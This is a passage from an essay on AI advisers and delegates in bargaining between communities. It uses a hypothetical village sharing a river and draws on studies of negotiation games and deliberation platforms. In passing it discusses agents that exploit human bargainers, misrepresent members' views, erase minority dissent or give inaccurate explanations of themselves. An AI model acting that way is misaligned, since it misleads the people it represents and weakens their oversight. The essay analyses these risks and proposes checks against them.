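Players reduced the value of some of the AI's suggestions. They changed 29 per cent of the offers they had requested from the adviser, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only about 30 per cent of players changed an offer after hearing from the coach. But each turn lasted 60 seconds and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond, so players had little time to think. Elders with a week to consider a draft might improve it.

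Zhu and colleagues also suggest that small, equal swaps can show that one is trustworthy. That has no value in a short game between strangers using false names, but it could matter a great deal to neighbours who will share a river for generations. An adviser therefore seems a better starting point for the village than a delegate.

### Harms observed and inferred

No agreement between cultural agents has yet bound anyone, so most claims about harm to communities are inferences from simulations or from other kinds of bargaining.

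One fear is that some groups will get worse terms. Researchers have observed copies of a model giving up more as sellers in Korean than in English, but it is an inference that a real community would lose out because of its language. A related fear is that agents will exploit people who bargain for themselves. In the chip games with delegates, players who made all their own offers captured on average 21.8 per cent of the group's possible gains, compared with 20.1 per cent for those who used the delegate and 17.9 per cent for players in groups without AI. This is mildly reassuring, but the advantage over groups without AI was not statistically significant, and better bargainers may have chosen to play unaided. The study also did not compare cultural groups.

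The claim that members would reject an agreement made in their name is also an inference. The changes players made to the adviser's offers support it somewhat, because a delegate they could not overrule would probably have submitted offers they disliked.

The loss of minority views is better documented. Models trained on survey answers have removed most of the disagreement among simulated Nigerians, and Habermolt's agents wrote more uniform opinions when they worked from memory. These findings suggest, but do not show, that a real minority would end up with a worse settlement.

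The risk increases when one model serves both sides. All agents hosted by Habermolt run on the same Google model. Using different models might not help much, because agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as alike (0.747). In the river case, if both delegates assumed that individuals should own the water, neither would challenge it, and a compromise between them would hide the error. Nobody has observed this in real talks between communities.

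Finally, people may begin to express themselves as their agent does. Low and colleagues think that users might change their views after reading a winning statement, but their site cannot separate this effect from other influences. Low and Duys add that people who send an agent to argue for them may lose the habit of arguing things through. If the villagers began to talk like their agent, its errors would also be harder to find. After a year of reading about "water rights", they might approve the phrase as their own. They should therefore record their views in their own words before they first use the model.

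### Checks the villagers can make

Outside experts can test whether a model handles conflicts of values competently. *Values in Conflict* (2026), from the conflict-resolution institute IFIT, argues that many differences in values are not faults. One culture may prize formality and another warmth, and the mismatch can contribute to a conflict even though neither preference is better.

IFIT proposes scoring AI systems from 0 to 3 on five abilities:

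- noticing that values conflict;
- treating reasonable opposing values as legitimate;
- suggesting ways to bridge them;
- helping users see the other side's perspective;
- recognising the system's own assumptions.

A mediator that called the elders' turns backward would score 0 for legitimacy. To score 3, it would have to argue well for both the turns and the elected board, and present both as workable. IFIT describes the scoring scheme as incomplete, and a good score would not show that the villagers recognise themselves in what the model says. IFIT also suggests that chatbots should by default follow the predominant values of a user's place and culture, which in the upstream village would suit the elders better than the women who disagree with them.

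The villagers should review the delegate's positions before the talks. Low and Duys recommend drawing on a research method that ties every claim about people's beliefs to something those people said. The village could require a quotation to support each sentence of the opening statement, and have reviewers mark each sentence "we decided this", "some of us think this" or "nobody said this". The line about one tradable right per adult would have failed this check.

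Women, young people and herders should be able to review the statement without the elders present. Interviewers should ask the most divisive questions in more than one way, because the wording can influence the answer. The model should also explain which facts about the village it treats as relevant and why, as Dunivin and colleagues recommend, so that someone can object if it assumes everyone defers to the elders. Once the village approves the statement, the delegate can read it out word for word, which leaves it little to interpret.

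The statement should record dissent. Salkin argues that people who speak for marginalised groups have a duty to consult them, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. For the village, this could mean writing "60 households want the elders to allot the water, and 40 want a board, partly because widows lose their turns". The delegate should not be able to delete the second half. The downstream side could exploit the division, so the village might give the full record only to the mediator and its own members, as long as the delegate never claims that everyone agrees.

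The village also needs a right to withdraw. Zhu and colleagues suggest a "veto window", in which the system shows the user a proposed deal and goes ahead unless the user stops it in time. Habermolt shows the risk of treating silence as consent. If villagers were as inactive as its users, only about 9 households in 100 would ever correct the delegate. A rule that needed 20 objections to stop a deal would let it through even if all nine objected, whereas a rule that needed 51 households to approve it would not. The approval rule will sometimes block a good agreement because people are busy, but the elders' existing turns would continue in the meantime.

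Withdrawal should cover earlier statements as well as the final deal. The delegate would need to keep a list of every draft that relied on a villager's words, so that each one can be corrected. Someone must also answer for mistakes. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes accountability as punishment from accountability as giving an explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Punishing a model would achieve nothing, and its explanations may not be accurate. The village should therefore name a person who approves each message before the delegate sends it, explains it at the next meeting, and loses the job if the villagers are dissatisfied.
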